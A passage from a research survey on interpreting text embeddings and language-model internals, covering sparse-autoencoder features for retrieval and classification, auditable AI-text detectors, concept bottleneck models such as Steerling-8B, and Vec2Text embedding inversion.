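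Other studies found that SAE features classify texts better than the original activations. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that one of these studies used the original activations only at the last token. In experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes that combined information from the whole text lost much of their apparent advantage when ordinary probes could also combine it.

Detection can also work without training a separate dictionary of directions. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) takes its directions from the matrix that turns Gemma 3-4B's final vectors into scores for the next token. This matrix is part of the trained language model. The paper reports that these directions kept 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy in sparse probing.

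Steering, which means changing activations to change a model's behavior, has produced similar results. CLaS-Bench, a test described in the survey, compares ways to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Steering with a direction computed as the difference between average activations scored 84.5 out of 100, while the corresponding method with SAE features scored 42.3. Asking for the language in an English prompt scored 67.7. The two steering methods used different layers, partly because SAEs were available for only five, so the gap doesn't measure the quality of the features alone.

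Chanin also cites AxBench, in which SAE steering did worse than prompting and simple directions. The result is disputed, and *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply with the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" in its title.

These comparisons matter less to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. A company with a million customer complaints can't train a probe for a problem it hasn't thought of, but it can read the labels of common features. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a probe for known concepts, and see a stronger case for SAEs when a reusable set of fine-grained features helps people discover new concepts.

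However, discovery relies on automatic labels, which a partly random SAE can also imitate. The company should therefore treat "complaints about damaged packaging" as a hypothesis and test it by reading a fresh sample of complaints. If the hypothesis holds up, it doesn't matter whether the feature it came from was atomic.

### A matching test for text embeddings

All the scores for partly random SAEs come from language model activations. Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and entirely random SAEs on CLIP, which produces embeddings, but they used its inner layers and judged example images by eye. Some trained features looked clearer, but many were ambiguous.

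A matching test for text embeddings would train the three controls on the same embeddings as the real SAE, with the same number of features, the same k and several random seeds. Peng and colleagues found that their largest SAEs were best at identifying categories such as species and continents. But they picked the best feature for each category, and a larger SAE has more features to pick from. A control with 131,072 features would show how much of the improvement comes from having more candidates.

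The labels would also need to be tested on near misses. Embedding models place related texts close together, so random directions may get readable labels even more easily than in a language model. A search task like that of Yang and colleagues would add a test that doesn't depend on labels. For example, one could match questions to their answers using trained features, random features and, for comparison, the full embeddings.

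One existing result is evidence against the directions being mostly random. In the Gemini SAE with 4,096 features, 87% of features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in an SAE trained from a different random seed. If two directions each keep a cosine of 0.8 with unrelated starting points and both turn toward the same concept, their cosine with each other is typically only about 0.36. Most directions in that SAE must therefore have moved much farther than the Soft-Frozen Decoder allows. With 32,768 features, only 54% had such a match, so the controls would be most informative for the larger SAEs.

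## Search and text detection on extracted features

Search engines and text classifiers can use sparse features instead of the dense vectors those features were extracted from. If such a system works well, the features contain the information the task needs, but people may not be able to interpret them, and the original model may not use them.

### Treating features as words

Keyword search engines have long ranked documents with BM25, a formula that scores each document by how often the query words occur in it. Rare words get more weight, each further occurrence of a word adds less than the one before, and a correction for length keeps long documents from ranking higher just because they contain more words.

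Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, apply this formula to the features of a sparse autoencoder. They start with a dense retriever, which is an embedding model trained for search, and leave its weights unchanged. The SAE learns to reconstruct the retriever's token vectors on general web text, without any examples of queries matched to documents. Every query and document then goes through the same steps:

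1. The retriever turns the text into one final vector per token.
2. The SAE's encoder converts each vector into strengths for 32,768 features and sets all but the 16 strongest to zero.
3. Adding up each feature's strengths over all tokens gives one list of numbers for the text.
4. Taking square roots reduces the influence of very strong features.
5. BM25 compares the query with each document, treating features as words and their strengths as word counts.

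The score of document d for query q is

score(q, d) = sum over j of w_j(q) × IDF_j × w_j(d) (k₁ + 1) / (w_j(d) + k₁ K_d)

where w_j is the strength of feature j after step 4. IDF_j, the inverse document frequency, is log((N − n_j + 0.5) / (n_j + 0.5)) for a feature that occurs in n_j of N documents. K_d is 1 for a document of average length and higher for longer ones. The constant k₁ controls how soon further strength stops adding to the score, and its default here is 8.

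Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents of equal length and someone searches for "where to buy a bicycle". Document A is "Purchasing a secondhand bike" and document B is "Where to park in the city". The query activates three features, each with a strength of 1.

| Feature | Documents with the feature | IDF | Strength in A | Strength in B | Adds to A's score | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
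| Buying | 20 | 3.87 | 2 | 0 | 6.96 | 0 |
| Bicycles | 10 | 4.55 | 2 | 0 | 8.18 | 0 |
| Places | 400 | 0.41 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.99 |

A scores 15.1 to 1.0, although the only word it shares with the query is "a". With a plain dot product of the strengths, the scores would have been closer, at 4 to 3, because it ignores how common the feature for places is.

This weighting makes a large difference. On five datasets, Latent Terms had an average nDCG@10 of 0.58 with BM25 and 0.38 with the dot product. nDCG@10 rewards putting relevant documents near the top of the first ten results and has a maximum of 1. The opposite held for SPLADE, a model trained to represent a text by weights for vocabulary words, including related words that the text doesn't contain. It scored 0.57 with the dot product and 0.46 with BM25.

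Clavié and colleagues attribute the difference to how frequencies are distributed. In ordinary language, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. BM25 was designed for this distribution. SAE features roughly follow it, while SPLADE's training discourages very common terms.

### Results on two benchmarks

The experiments used three retrievers. Contriever and the newer Nomic represent each text as a single vector. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps one vector per token and scores texts as ColBERT does. The table compares each retriever's usual scoring with Latent Terms on BEIR, a collection of 15 search datasets, and on LIMIT. The LIMIT figures are the share of relevant documents among the first 20 results.

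| | BEIR, usual scoring | BEIR, Latent Terms | LIMIT, usual scoring | LIMIT, Latent Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 | 3% | 51% |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 | not reported | not reported |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 | 86% | 83% |
| BERT, not trained for search | not reported | 0.245 | not reported | not reported |
| BM25 on ordinary words | 0.419 | – | 95% | – |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.502 | – | 67% | – |

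Contriever improved on 12 of the 15 BEIR datasets. With Nomic, Latent Terms has a small lead over the model's own scoring only when BM25's constants are tuned to each dataset. On the 14 datasets with both tuned and untuned results, Latent Terms averages 0.536 with tuning and 0.527 with the default constants, compared with 0.530 for Nomic's own scoring. Even a tie is notable because the features were not trained on any search task.

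BERT serves as a control. Features extracted from it in the same way did much worse than BM25 on ordinary words, so most of the useful information must come from the retrievers' training for search. The comparison has no matching control for the SAE, such as random feature directions on a trained retriever, so we can't tell how much the result depends on learning the right directions.

LIMIT tests a weakness of single vectors. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of coordinates limits which sets of documents can be a query's top results. With only one coordinate, for example, documents at 1, 2 and 3 could rank only in that order or the reverse, so no query would return 1 and 3 as its top two.

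On LIMIT, Latent Terms found about 19 times as many relevant documents as Contriever's usual scoring. Clavié and colleagues conclude that single-vector retrievers are weak because of how they score documents, not because of what they represent. But besides adding sparse features, Latent Terms uses the token vectors from before Contriever merges them into one. Matching those token vectors directly, as ColBERT does, might find as many relevant documents without sparse features. For GTE-ModernColBERT, which already matches tokens, Latent Terms brought no improvement in the first 20 results, but it raised the share of relevant documents found in the first 1,000 from 88% to 98%.

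Gemini 3 Pro sorted the features into three types. About a third track a particular word, such as "bridge", in any context. About a tenth track a narrow meaning, such as buying, whether the text contains "bought" or "purchase". The rest track broad topics such as archaeology. The team reviewed 500 of these classifications and agreed with all of them, but a feature's type alone is not enough to predict when it is active. The study also doesn't test whether the retrievers use these features in their scoring.

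### Features of the whole text's vector

An earlier system, concept-level sparse retrieval, also scores features with a version of BM25 but takes them from a retriever's final vector for the whole passage. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) tested it on questions from MS MARCO, a large search dataset. Each question scores 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage, or 0 if no correct passage is in the top ten, and the scores are averaged. The retriever, SimLM, scored 0.411. The best version with features scored 0.368 and a more efficient one scored 0.343, which are 10% and 17% lower, even though the SAE was trained on the same passages used in the search.

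The SAE probably caused most of this loss. When Park and colleagues rebuilt each dense vector from about 128 features and searched with the rebuilt vectors, the score had already fallen to 0.371. Latent Terms can keep more detail because it selects 16 features per token, which allows up to 1,600 for a passage of 100 tokens. However, the two studies used different retrievers and tests, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

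Park and colleagues have better evidence that people can interpret their features. Given descriptions of a passage's features, annotators picked the right passage out of ten in 94% of cases. In another test, they saw two passages, with feature descriptions for both and for the query, and predicted which passage SimLM had ranked higher. They were right 92% of the time even when SimLM had preferred an irrelevant passage to a relevant one, so they weren't just choosing the more relevant passage. But they could also read the passages themselves, so the accuracy doesn't show how much the descriptions helped.

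An SAE with 128 active features preserved more of SimLM's search quality than one with 32, but its features were harder to interpret. A language model trying to spot the one text out of ten that did not activate a feature succeeded 76% of the time with 128 active features and 86% with 32.

Another option is to keep training the features for search. *From Tokens to Concepts* (Zong, Vast and colleagues, 2026) replaces SPLADE's vocabulary with SAE features and then trains the whole model on search examples. The resulting model performs about as well as SPLADE with less computation. The experiments also confirm an earlier finding that starting from random directions works less well, which is some evidence that the SAE's training helps. But the additional training can change what a feature responds to, so a description written beforehand may no longer fit.

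*Visual Words Meet BM25* (Han, Park and Seo, 2026) applies the approach to images. It uses features of image patches to find candidates, then ranks them with dense vectors.

### Explaining the score a retriever already gives

*Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains a dense search engine's results without replacing its scoring. Word-pair scores don't show which meaning a query and a document share, so *Xetrieval* looks for features that are active in both texts and presents the descriptions of those features as the explanation.

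A direct comparison can miss meanings that are only implicit in a document's embedding. Cai and colleagues therefore had a language model write a summary, a statement of purpose and a set of questions and answers for each of 11,796 documents. They trained three small networks to predict the embeddings of these texts from the embedding of the original document. For a new document, the networks produce three additional vectors without needing the texts. A feature counts as shared if it is active in the query and in at least one of the document's four vectors.

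In one example, the query is about Marx's theory of profit and the document is about surplus value. An ordinary SAE found only two shared features, "economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval gave a much more useful explanation, with features for wage labor, for surplus value and profit, and for income distribution.

But the features for surplus value and income distribution were inactive in the document's original embedding, which is the only version of the document that the retriever scores. The additional networks may have made an implicit meaning explicit, or they may have added content typical of such documents. Cai and colleagues therefore tested the features on the original embedding by removing its component along the features' directions. For example, if the query is (0.8, 0.6) and the document is (0.6, 0.8), their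 cosine similarity is 0.96. Removing the direction (1, 0) from the document leaves only its second coordinate, and the similarity falls to 0.6.

Removing the shared features lowered the similarity on all seven datasets, and by more on average than removing the same number of features found by the ordinary SAE. Removing features that were active only in the document raised the similarity overall. The score therefore depends on the selected directions, which gives Xetrieval evidence about the original model that Latent Terms lacks. These results are weaker evidence that the descriptions are accurate, because removing directions shared by the query and document should lower their similarity whatever those directions mean. In a separate test, a language model used the descriptions to predict which texts activated each feature. It did better with Xetrieval's features than with those of the ordinary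 SAE or an untrained one.

### Readable variables for a classifier of coordinates

When a classifier takes an embedding as input, SHAP can score human-readable features instead of individual coordinates. To do this, it has to run the classifier on new combinations of feature values, which requires a way to convert those values back into an embedding.

Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, need only the opposite translation, from model inputs to readable variables. Their method works roughly as follows:

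1. Take a set of background inputs, replace some of their coordinates with those of the input to explain, and record the classifier's output for each mixture.
2. Translate every mixture into readable variables.
3. For each combination of readable values that SHAP needs, average the recorded outputs, giving more weight to mixtures with similar values.
4. Calculate Shapley values from these averages.

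Suppose a lender's classifier works on embeddings of application letters, and the readable variables are "has a job" and "has debts". SHAP needs the classifier's output for an applicant with a job and no debts. These two facts don't determine a single embedding, so the output has to be estimated. If the two closest mixtures have outputs of 0.8 and 0.6 and are weighted equally, the estimate is their average, 0.7.

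Bitton and colleagues compared the results with those of ordinary SHAP in a test with eight artificial variables and a reversible translation. With 200 background examples, the average cosine similarity between the two explanations was 0.93. This similarity fell when they added noise to the translation.

They also explained a classifier that rates the attractiveness of celebrities' faces, using 39 attributes such as "smiling". The choice of background examples could affect the results. For one photograph, "high cheekbones" dropped from seventh place to below ninth when the number of background examples rose from 50 to 150. *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (Malach, Meiseles and colleagues, 2025) adds a faithfulness test on dSprites and examples from language processing and cybersecurity.

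The variables are readable by design, but the scores don't show that the classifier uses them. Suppose the lender's classifier ignores jobs and reacts to spelling, and applicants with jobs tend to spell better. The classifier will then give higher outputs for the mixtures closest to "has a job", so having a job gets a positive score. Bitton and colleagues found that their scores for faces agreed with the correlations between the attributes and attractiveness in the data, but we would expect the same agreement if the method merely reproduced those correlations.

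Embeddings add another problem, because a mixture of two embeddings' coordinates may not correspond to any text and depends on the choice of axes.

### A detector of AI-written text

Developers can build a classifier from readable features instead of explaining a finished one. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to detectors of AI-written text, whose results can determine whether a student is accused of cheating.

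The method takes activations from four layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B, converts them into SAE features, and records each feature's highest strength anywhere in the document. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describes each feature based on 10 documents, then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature is active in 50 documents. The method keeps only features whose predicted and true strengths have a rank correlation of at least 0.7. A logistic regression then classifies each document using a weighted sum of feature strengths.

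The table compares three versions of this design with a dense detector, made by fine-tuning all of Gemma, and with gram2vec, which uses more than 930 linguistic features such as punctuation and parts of speech. The numbers are F1 scores out of 100. The first column covers texts like those in the training data, and the others cover less familiar texts.

| Detector | COLING, familiar | COLING, first new set | COLING, second new set | RAID |
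|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense detector | 98.0 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| gram2vec | 77.9 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Features of the dense detector | 96.8 | 84.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Features of ordinary Gemma | 89.4 | 88.6 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Features of ordinary Gemma, SAE adapted to the task's texts | 91.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

A version of the dense detector that used only its readable features nearly matched its F1 scores, and did better on RAID. The readable version did worse when false positives had to be rare. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, it caught 65% of the AI texts in RAID, while the dense detector caught 75%.

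The adapted SAE on ordinary Gemma did best on most of the unfamiliar texts, but it doesn't explain the dense detector, because its features come from a model that was never fine-tuned for detection. Its advantage may come from leaving Gemma unchanged rather than from the sparse features. A logistic regression on Gemma's original activations would help separate these explanations, but the baselines don't include one.

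### What an auditor can check

All the trained detectors, including gram2vec, distinguished human peer reviews from AI-written ones almost perfectly. The readable features suggest why. One of the strongest signs of a review by GPT-4o was "double colons following bolded markdown section headers", which occurred in 54,293 AI reviews and only 11 human ones. Signs of a human author included using "seem" or "seems" to express an opinion.

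Someone who sees this list can ask whether a formatting habit is a fair reason to accuse a reviewer, and remove the feature if it isn't. This resembles the discovery that the word "Posting" predicted atheist texts, except that the auditor gets a description of a pattern across many documents instead of a score for one word in one document. On COLING, the top features of the version with ordinary Gemma and an unadapted SAE included HTML attributes and software license text, which indicate a document's source more than who wrote it.

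Dugan and colleagues checked the descriptions by asking a language model to rewrite documents to remove one feature at a time. They compared the resulting change in the detector's output with the importance they had calculated for the feature. The rank correlations were 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 for COLING. The rewriting also changed other features, so some disagreement is expected even if the descriptions are right.

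They then gave the language model the whole list of features that had marked a text as AI-written. After three rounds of rewriting, 60% to 100% of the texts passed as human, compared with at most 8.7% after a simple request to sound more human. This is good evidence that the lists contain most of what the detectors respond to, but publishing them would also help people evade detection.

Some descriptions are too broad. A feature might be active on "Tom" only after "Hello", but if every "Tom" in the sample follows "Hello", the description "the word Tom" will get a perfect score. When the team turned a selection of descriptions into search patterns, about half matched the features almost perfectly and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

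These checks apply to the readable detectors and don't establish that the dense detector uses the same features to reach its decisions. An institution needs to know whether it does if the dense detector stays in use and the features only serve to explain it, but not if a readable detector is used for the actual decisions.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool meant for classifiers that stay in use. The paper's example is a BERT model that sorts news into four topics, with an SAE of 6,144 features. A user can rank the features by a particular error, such as labeling technology news as business, and read the passages that activate them.

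Five doctoral students tried the tool and generally liked it, but some found features that they couldn't interpret. They also wanted to see whole articles, because a short passage didn't always show whether the model or the supposedly correct label was wrong. Kerrigan and colleagues warn that the rankings are correlations. For example, if most articles about game consoles end up under business, a feature for consoles would rank high even if the classifier was reacting to sales figures in the same articles.

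### From features back to words

Sparse features can also be an intermediate step toward scores for input words. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, try this with a ModernBERT classifier that predicts Alzheimer's disease from texts generated from patients' records. They train an SAE on the classifier's last layer, score its features with standard attribution methods, and carry the scores back to the input:

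Φ_k = sum over i of ψ_i × ∂a_i/∂x_k

Here ψ_i is the importance of feature i, a_i is its strength, and x_k is an input number. The slope ∂a_i/∂x_k is how fast the feature's strength changes with that input.

The sum loses the information that made the features useful, because a word's effects on different features can cancel out, as with "cheap" in a hotel review. Showing the separate terms for each word would avoid this.

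The team also trained a network to combine six attribution methods into one explanation. The training rewarded stability, which means giving similar inputs similar explanations. With this network, the SAE reduced one measure of instability from 5.1 to 1.6 for patients with Alzheimer's. For standard gradient methods, the same measure was about 5.6 with or without the SAE. The benefit is therefore mostly limited to explanations from a network trained to be stable. A stable explanation can also be unfaithful, since giving every patient the same explanation would be perfectly stable.

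Mamalakis and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the medical relevance of the highest-scoring tokens. It found signs of cognitive decline and demographic risk factors among the tokens from the versions with the SAE, while the version without it highlighted things like the number of instructions in a task. No clinicians took part. The classifier was also only 72% accurate at distinguishing patients from healthy people, so even a faithful explanation would often explain a wrong diagnosis.

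## Language models built around named concepts

People describe sparse features after training, and a description may be too broad or may belong to a feature the model doesn't use. With a concept bottleneck model, developers instead name the concepts before training. The model predicts how strongly each concept is present in the input and computes its answer from those predictions alone.

Suppose a lender's model reads application letters and predicts two concepts, "has a steady job" and "has other debts", each on a scale from 0 to 1. It then calculates

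score = 2 × job − 1.5 × debts

A letter with 0.9 for the job and 0.2 for debts scores 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. The two terms are the explanation, so the lender needs no separate attribution method. A loan officer who knows that the applicant has large debts can also raise the debts value from 0.2 to 1, which lowers the score to 0.3.

Training such a model requires labels for the concepts as well as for the answers. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that labeling the concepts takes a lot of expert work. Language models can supply these labels instead, but some are unreliable, so Li and Huai estimate the labels' uncertainty and account for it during training.

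### Embeddings made of yes-or-no answers

The same idea works for embeddings. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, have a language model answer a list of yes-or-no questions about a text. The answers are the coordinates, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Here is an example with three questions:

| Text | Is it about sports? | Is it a command? | Does it mention a time? |
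|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Warm up for the match by noon" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: "The home team won" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: "File your tax return by Friday" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The dot product of A and C is 2 and that of A and B is 1, so A is closer to the tax reminder than to the other sports text. This is because, as the table shows, A and C are both commands and both mention a time. Someone who cares more about the topic can double the first column, which raises the dot product of A and B to 4 and leaves that of A and C at 2.

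Benara and colleagues mainly used their embeddings to predict brain activity in three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of spoken stories in a brain scanner. They used GPT-4 to write 674 questions and smaller language models to answer them for every stretch of ten words. A linear model then predicted the scans from the answers. The predictions correlated with the real scans at 0.116 on average, which was 26% better than an older readable embedding with 985 coordinates and 5% better than BERT, but 7% worse than the best Llama model. For one participant, using only 29 questions still gave better predictions than the older readable embedding.

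The results for search were weaker. With 2,000 questions, the average score (1 divided by the rank of the correct document) was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for BM25 on ordinary words. Combining the two methods raised the score to 0.80. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, question-based embeddings don't yet seem to match ordinary ones, probably because it is hard to find questions that suit all kinds of texts.

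They also take a lot of computation, because every question requires another run of the language model. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) puts up to 20 questions in one prompt and trains a separate model on the answers. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) asks GPT-4o mini a whole set of questions at once. Benara and colleagues trained a small model to answer all 674 questions in a single run. Its answers matched the original ones 88.5% of the time and predicted the brain scans almost as well.

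Language models can answer a clear question incorrectly. On one dataset, they were close to chance on "Is the input about math research?" The texts that should have gotten a "no" came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered "yes" to most of them. A reader would take this coordinate to mean mathematics, but it responds to almost any text full of numbers and formulas.

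### How Steerling-8B uses concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Guide Labs built around named concepts. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the positions within a block in any order.

To obtain the concepts, the team had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. They clustered the tags, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". A smaller model then labeled the 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining text.

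These labels apply to whole passages, while Steerling predicts concepts for each token. Training therefore uses the probability that a concept occurs at least once in the passage. If a passage has two tokens and the prediction for each is 0.5, that probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The concepts enter the computation after the last transformer layer. Let h be the vector there for one token position. Steerling splits it into three parts before computing the scores for possible tokens:

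h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is the sum of the embeddings of the named concepts, each multiplied by its predicted value between 0 and 1. The second, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains of h.

Suppose h is (3, 1) and the weights for the token "racket" are (1, 0.4), so its score is 3.4. The concept "tennis" has the embedding (2, 0) and a value of 0.9, and one unknown concept has the embedding (0, 1) and a value of 0.5.

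| Part | Vector | Contribution to "racket" |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 |
| Unknown concept | (0, 0.5) | 0.2 |
| Residual | (1.2, 0.5) | 1.4 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 3.4 |

The decomposition is exact, as the team says, because the residual makes the parts add up to h whatever the other parts are. Replacing "tennis" with a random direction would still give a total of 3.4, so exactness proves little. The table is informative only if the named concepts account for much of the prediction and their names are accurate.

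### The variable and its description

The team defines a concept as a variable the model computes with, paired with text that people read. Here the variable consists of the value 0.9 and the embedding (2, 0). The text consists of a short label, a one-sentence description and a set of characteristic words. The descriptions existed before the model did, so showing that they make sense is no evidence that the model's variables match them.

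To test the descriptions, the team showed people words that are unusually common in passages with a given concept. Across 100 concepts, people rated the words as a recognizable concept in 55% of responses and as noise in 17%. In a second round with 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fit the words, without knowing who had written each name. On a scale from 1 to 5, the automatic names averaged 3.98 and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names of other, similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

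To test the variables, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept's embedding promotes most. The finished model averaged 3.8 out of 5, where 3 means that the tokens partially represent the concept and 4 means that they mostly do. This test checks how a concept affects the output, but not which texts activate it or what else its value might encode.

### Tracing an output to tokens, concepts and training texts

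The team requires that users can trace any output to concepts, input tokens and training data. To trace an output to concepts, they add up contributions like those in the table over all tokens of a passage.

The attribution to an input token is the output with the token minus the output without it. A model trained only on complete texts has to extrapolate when a token is missing, so its output may change because the input is unusual and not because the token mattered. Steerling was trained with masked tokens throughout, so it handles inputs with missing tokens as normal inputs. Its developers kept masking users' prompts during instruction tuning for this reason. BERT has the same advantage, but models trained only to predict the next token do not.

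In practice, however, Steerling's token scores come from integrated gradients, with the mask embedding as the baseline. The team argues that the whole path from the mask to the word lies within the training distribution, but only its two ends do, as with other straight paths between token embeddings. Masking each token and rerunning the model would avoid this problem and follow the team's own definition.

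Steerling searches about 11 billion passages of training data for those most similar to its output. The team notes that even the most similar passage may have had no effect on the output. A different embedding model encoded the stored passages, and a small network translates Steerling's vectors into that model's space. The results therefore depend partly on which texts that model encodes similarly, although the team wants them to reflect Steerling's own representations.

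### The cost in performance

To measure how much the concepts hurt performance, the team trained models of 10 million to 5 billion parameters with and without them, using both diffusion and ordinary next-token prediction. With more computation, the loss fell somewhat faster in the models with concepts, so there was no sign that the concepts hurt larger models more. This is partly because the long list of concepts accounts for about 89% of all parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

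Steerling used about 250 times as much computation as the largest runs in this comparison, and there is no matching model without concepts, so the team compared it with other models of similar size. The table shows average scores, in percent, on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning and six after.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
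| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling scores about 10% below the average of the models it is compared with, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from the concepts and how much from less training. The gap is wider after instruction tuning, when LLaDA, another diffusion model, scores 21 points higher than Steerling.

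### Can users control the concepts?

Steerling's users can strengthen a concept by adding its direction to the vectors in several layers. The team tested this on 72 random concepts. A language model rated each generated text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The last column gives the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
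| After pretraining, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering introduced the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but produced worse text. At first, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The team concluded that this was because training had not included such interventions, so they added four short phases that injected concepts and rewarded the model for activating them and for producing their characteristic words. In a separate comparison, these phases raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14 but hardly changed the concept rating (1.21 to 1.24).

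The results show that users can influence the output through named concepts. They are weaker evidence that the concepts play the same role without steering, because the model was trained to respond to the injections.

Weakening a concept can also affect unrelated tokens. When the team subtracted the publishing concept, tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because their weights pointed the opposite way. Steerling now lowers only the scores of tokens the concept promotes.

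### Leakage

A concept's value can contain information that isn't in its name. Suppose the lender's model gives "has a steady job" a value of 0.81 for a man and 0.79 for a woman with the same job. Both values mean "yes", but 100 × (job − 0.8) is 1 for the man and −1 for the woman. A later step that uses this formula discriminates by sex, while the explanation attributes the difference to the job. The explanation's arithmetic is correct, but the concept's name doesn't show that its value also depends on the applicant's sex.

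One remedy is to replace the predicted values with the true labels, 0 or 1, during training, so that later steps can't learn to use the decimals. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does this on a schedule. Steerling starts with only the true labels, then gets them half the time, and finally uses only its own predictions, as it does after training. In a trial with a smaller model, phasing out the labels completely during pretraining reduced the match between names and promoted tokens from about 3.7 to 2.6. The labels evidently improve this match, but it doesn't measure leakage. Training a probe to predict something like sex from the values of unrelated concepts would test for leakage more directly.

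### What the residual carries

The residual can contain anything the concepts omit. Removing it from the smaller model clearly reduced performance. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, accuracy was 31% without the residual and 36% with it. The team therefore kept the residual but randomly dropped it during training so that the model would rely on it less.

The concepts account for 89% of the finished model's prediction by the team's measure, which would give 59% in the tennis example. But the 89% includes the unknown concepts, so the share people can read may be much smaller. Training also penalizes correlation between the named and unknown parts, but this doesn't rule out all overlap. For example, if x is −1, 0 and 1 equally often, x and x² are uncorrelated even though x determines x².

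The residual also makes it harder to remove a concept. If we set "tennis" to 0 in the example and recalculate the residual, the new residual absorbs the change and the score for "racket" stays at 3.4. If we keep the old residual, the score falls to 1.6, but most of that comes from the residual, which still points largely in the tennis direction.

### When the list doesn't fit the task

Most of Steerling's concepts describe topics, and about 38% belong to science. A lender who wants to know whether a model reacts to income lost during parental leave may find no concept for it. An unknown concept might represent it, but someone would have to find and name that concept after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

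Question-based embeddings are easier to adapt. When Benara and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose the relevant questions from a list of 100, it kept about 26 on average, which doubled a measure of how well the embeddings separated different classes of text. In *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), the network learns its own concepts at several layers instead of using a fixed list, so their meanings aren't known in advance. *From Found to Designed* (2026), a position paper on where developers can build concepts into language models, recommends choosing according to the available computation, the need for later audits and how far developers are willing to change the architecture.

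A fixed list of concepts has an advantage over sparse autoencoders, whose features can differ from one random seed to the next. Two models trained with the same list share those concepts, so users can compare the models concept by concept, even if they rely on the concepts to different degrees.

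## Describing internal vectors in plain language

Steerling-8B's explanations can use only the concepts on its list, whereas plain English isn't limited to a fixed list. Researchers can turn a vector into English in two ways, either by recovering the text that produced it or by having a language model describe it.

### Recovering a text from its embedding

Text-embedding inversion means reconstructing a text from its embedding alone. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treat this as a search. Given an embedding e and an embedding model φ, they look for the text x that maximizes

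cos(φ(x), e)

which is the cosine similarity between the embedding of x and the one they have. Trying every possible text would take far too long, so their method, Vec2Text, starts with a guess and improves it:

1. A trained network writes a first guess based on e.
2. The embedding model embeds the guess.
3. A second network reads the guess, its embedding, e, and the difference between the two embeddings, then writes a corrected text.
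4. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 50 times.

A more thorough version keeps several candidate texts in each round and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to e. The table shows the share of texts that the method recovered exactly.

| Embedding model and text length | First guess | 50 corrections | 50 corrections, several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0% | 41% | 92% |
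| OpenAI's ada-002, about 32 tokens | 0% | 15% | 61% |
| OpenAI's ada-002, about 81 tokens | 1% | 3% | 8% |

Vec2Text still got most of the words right in the longer texts. The team also tested it on 32-token excerpts from hospital notes that contained invented patient names. It recovered only 26% of these excerpts exactly, but 89% of the full names.

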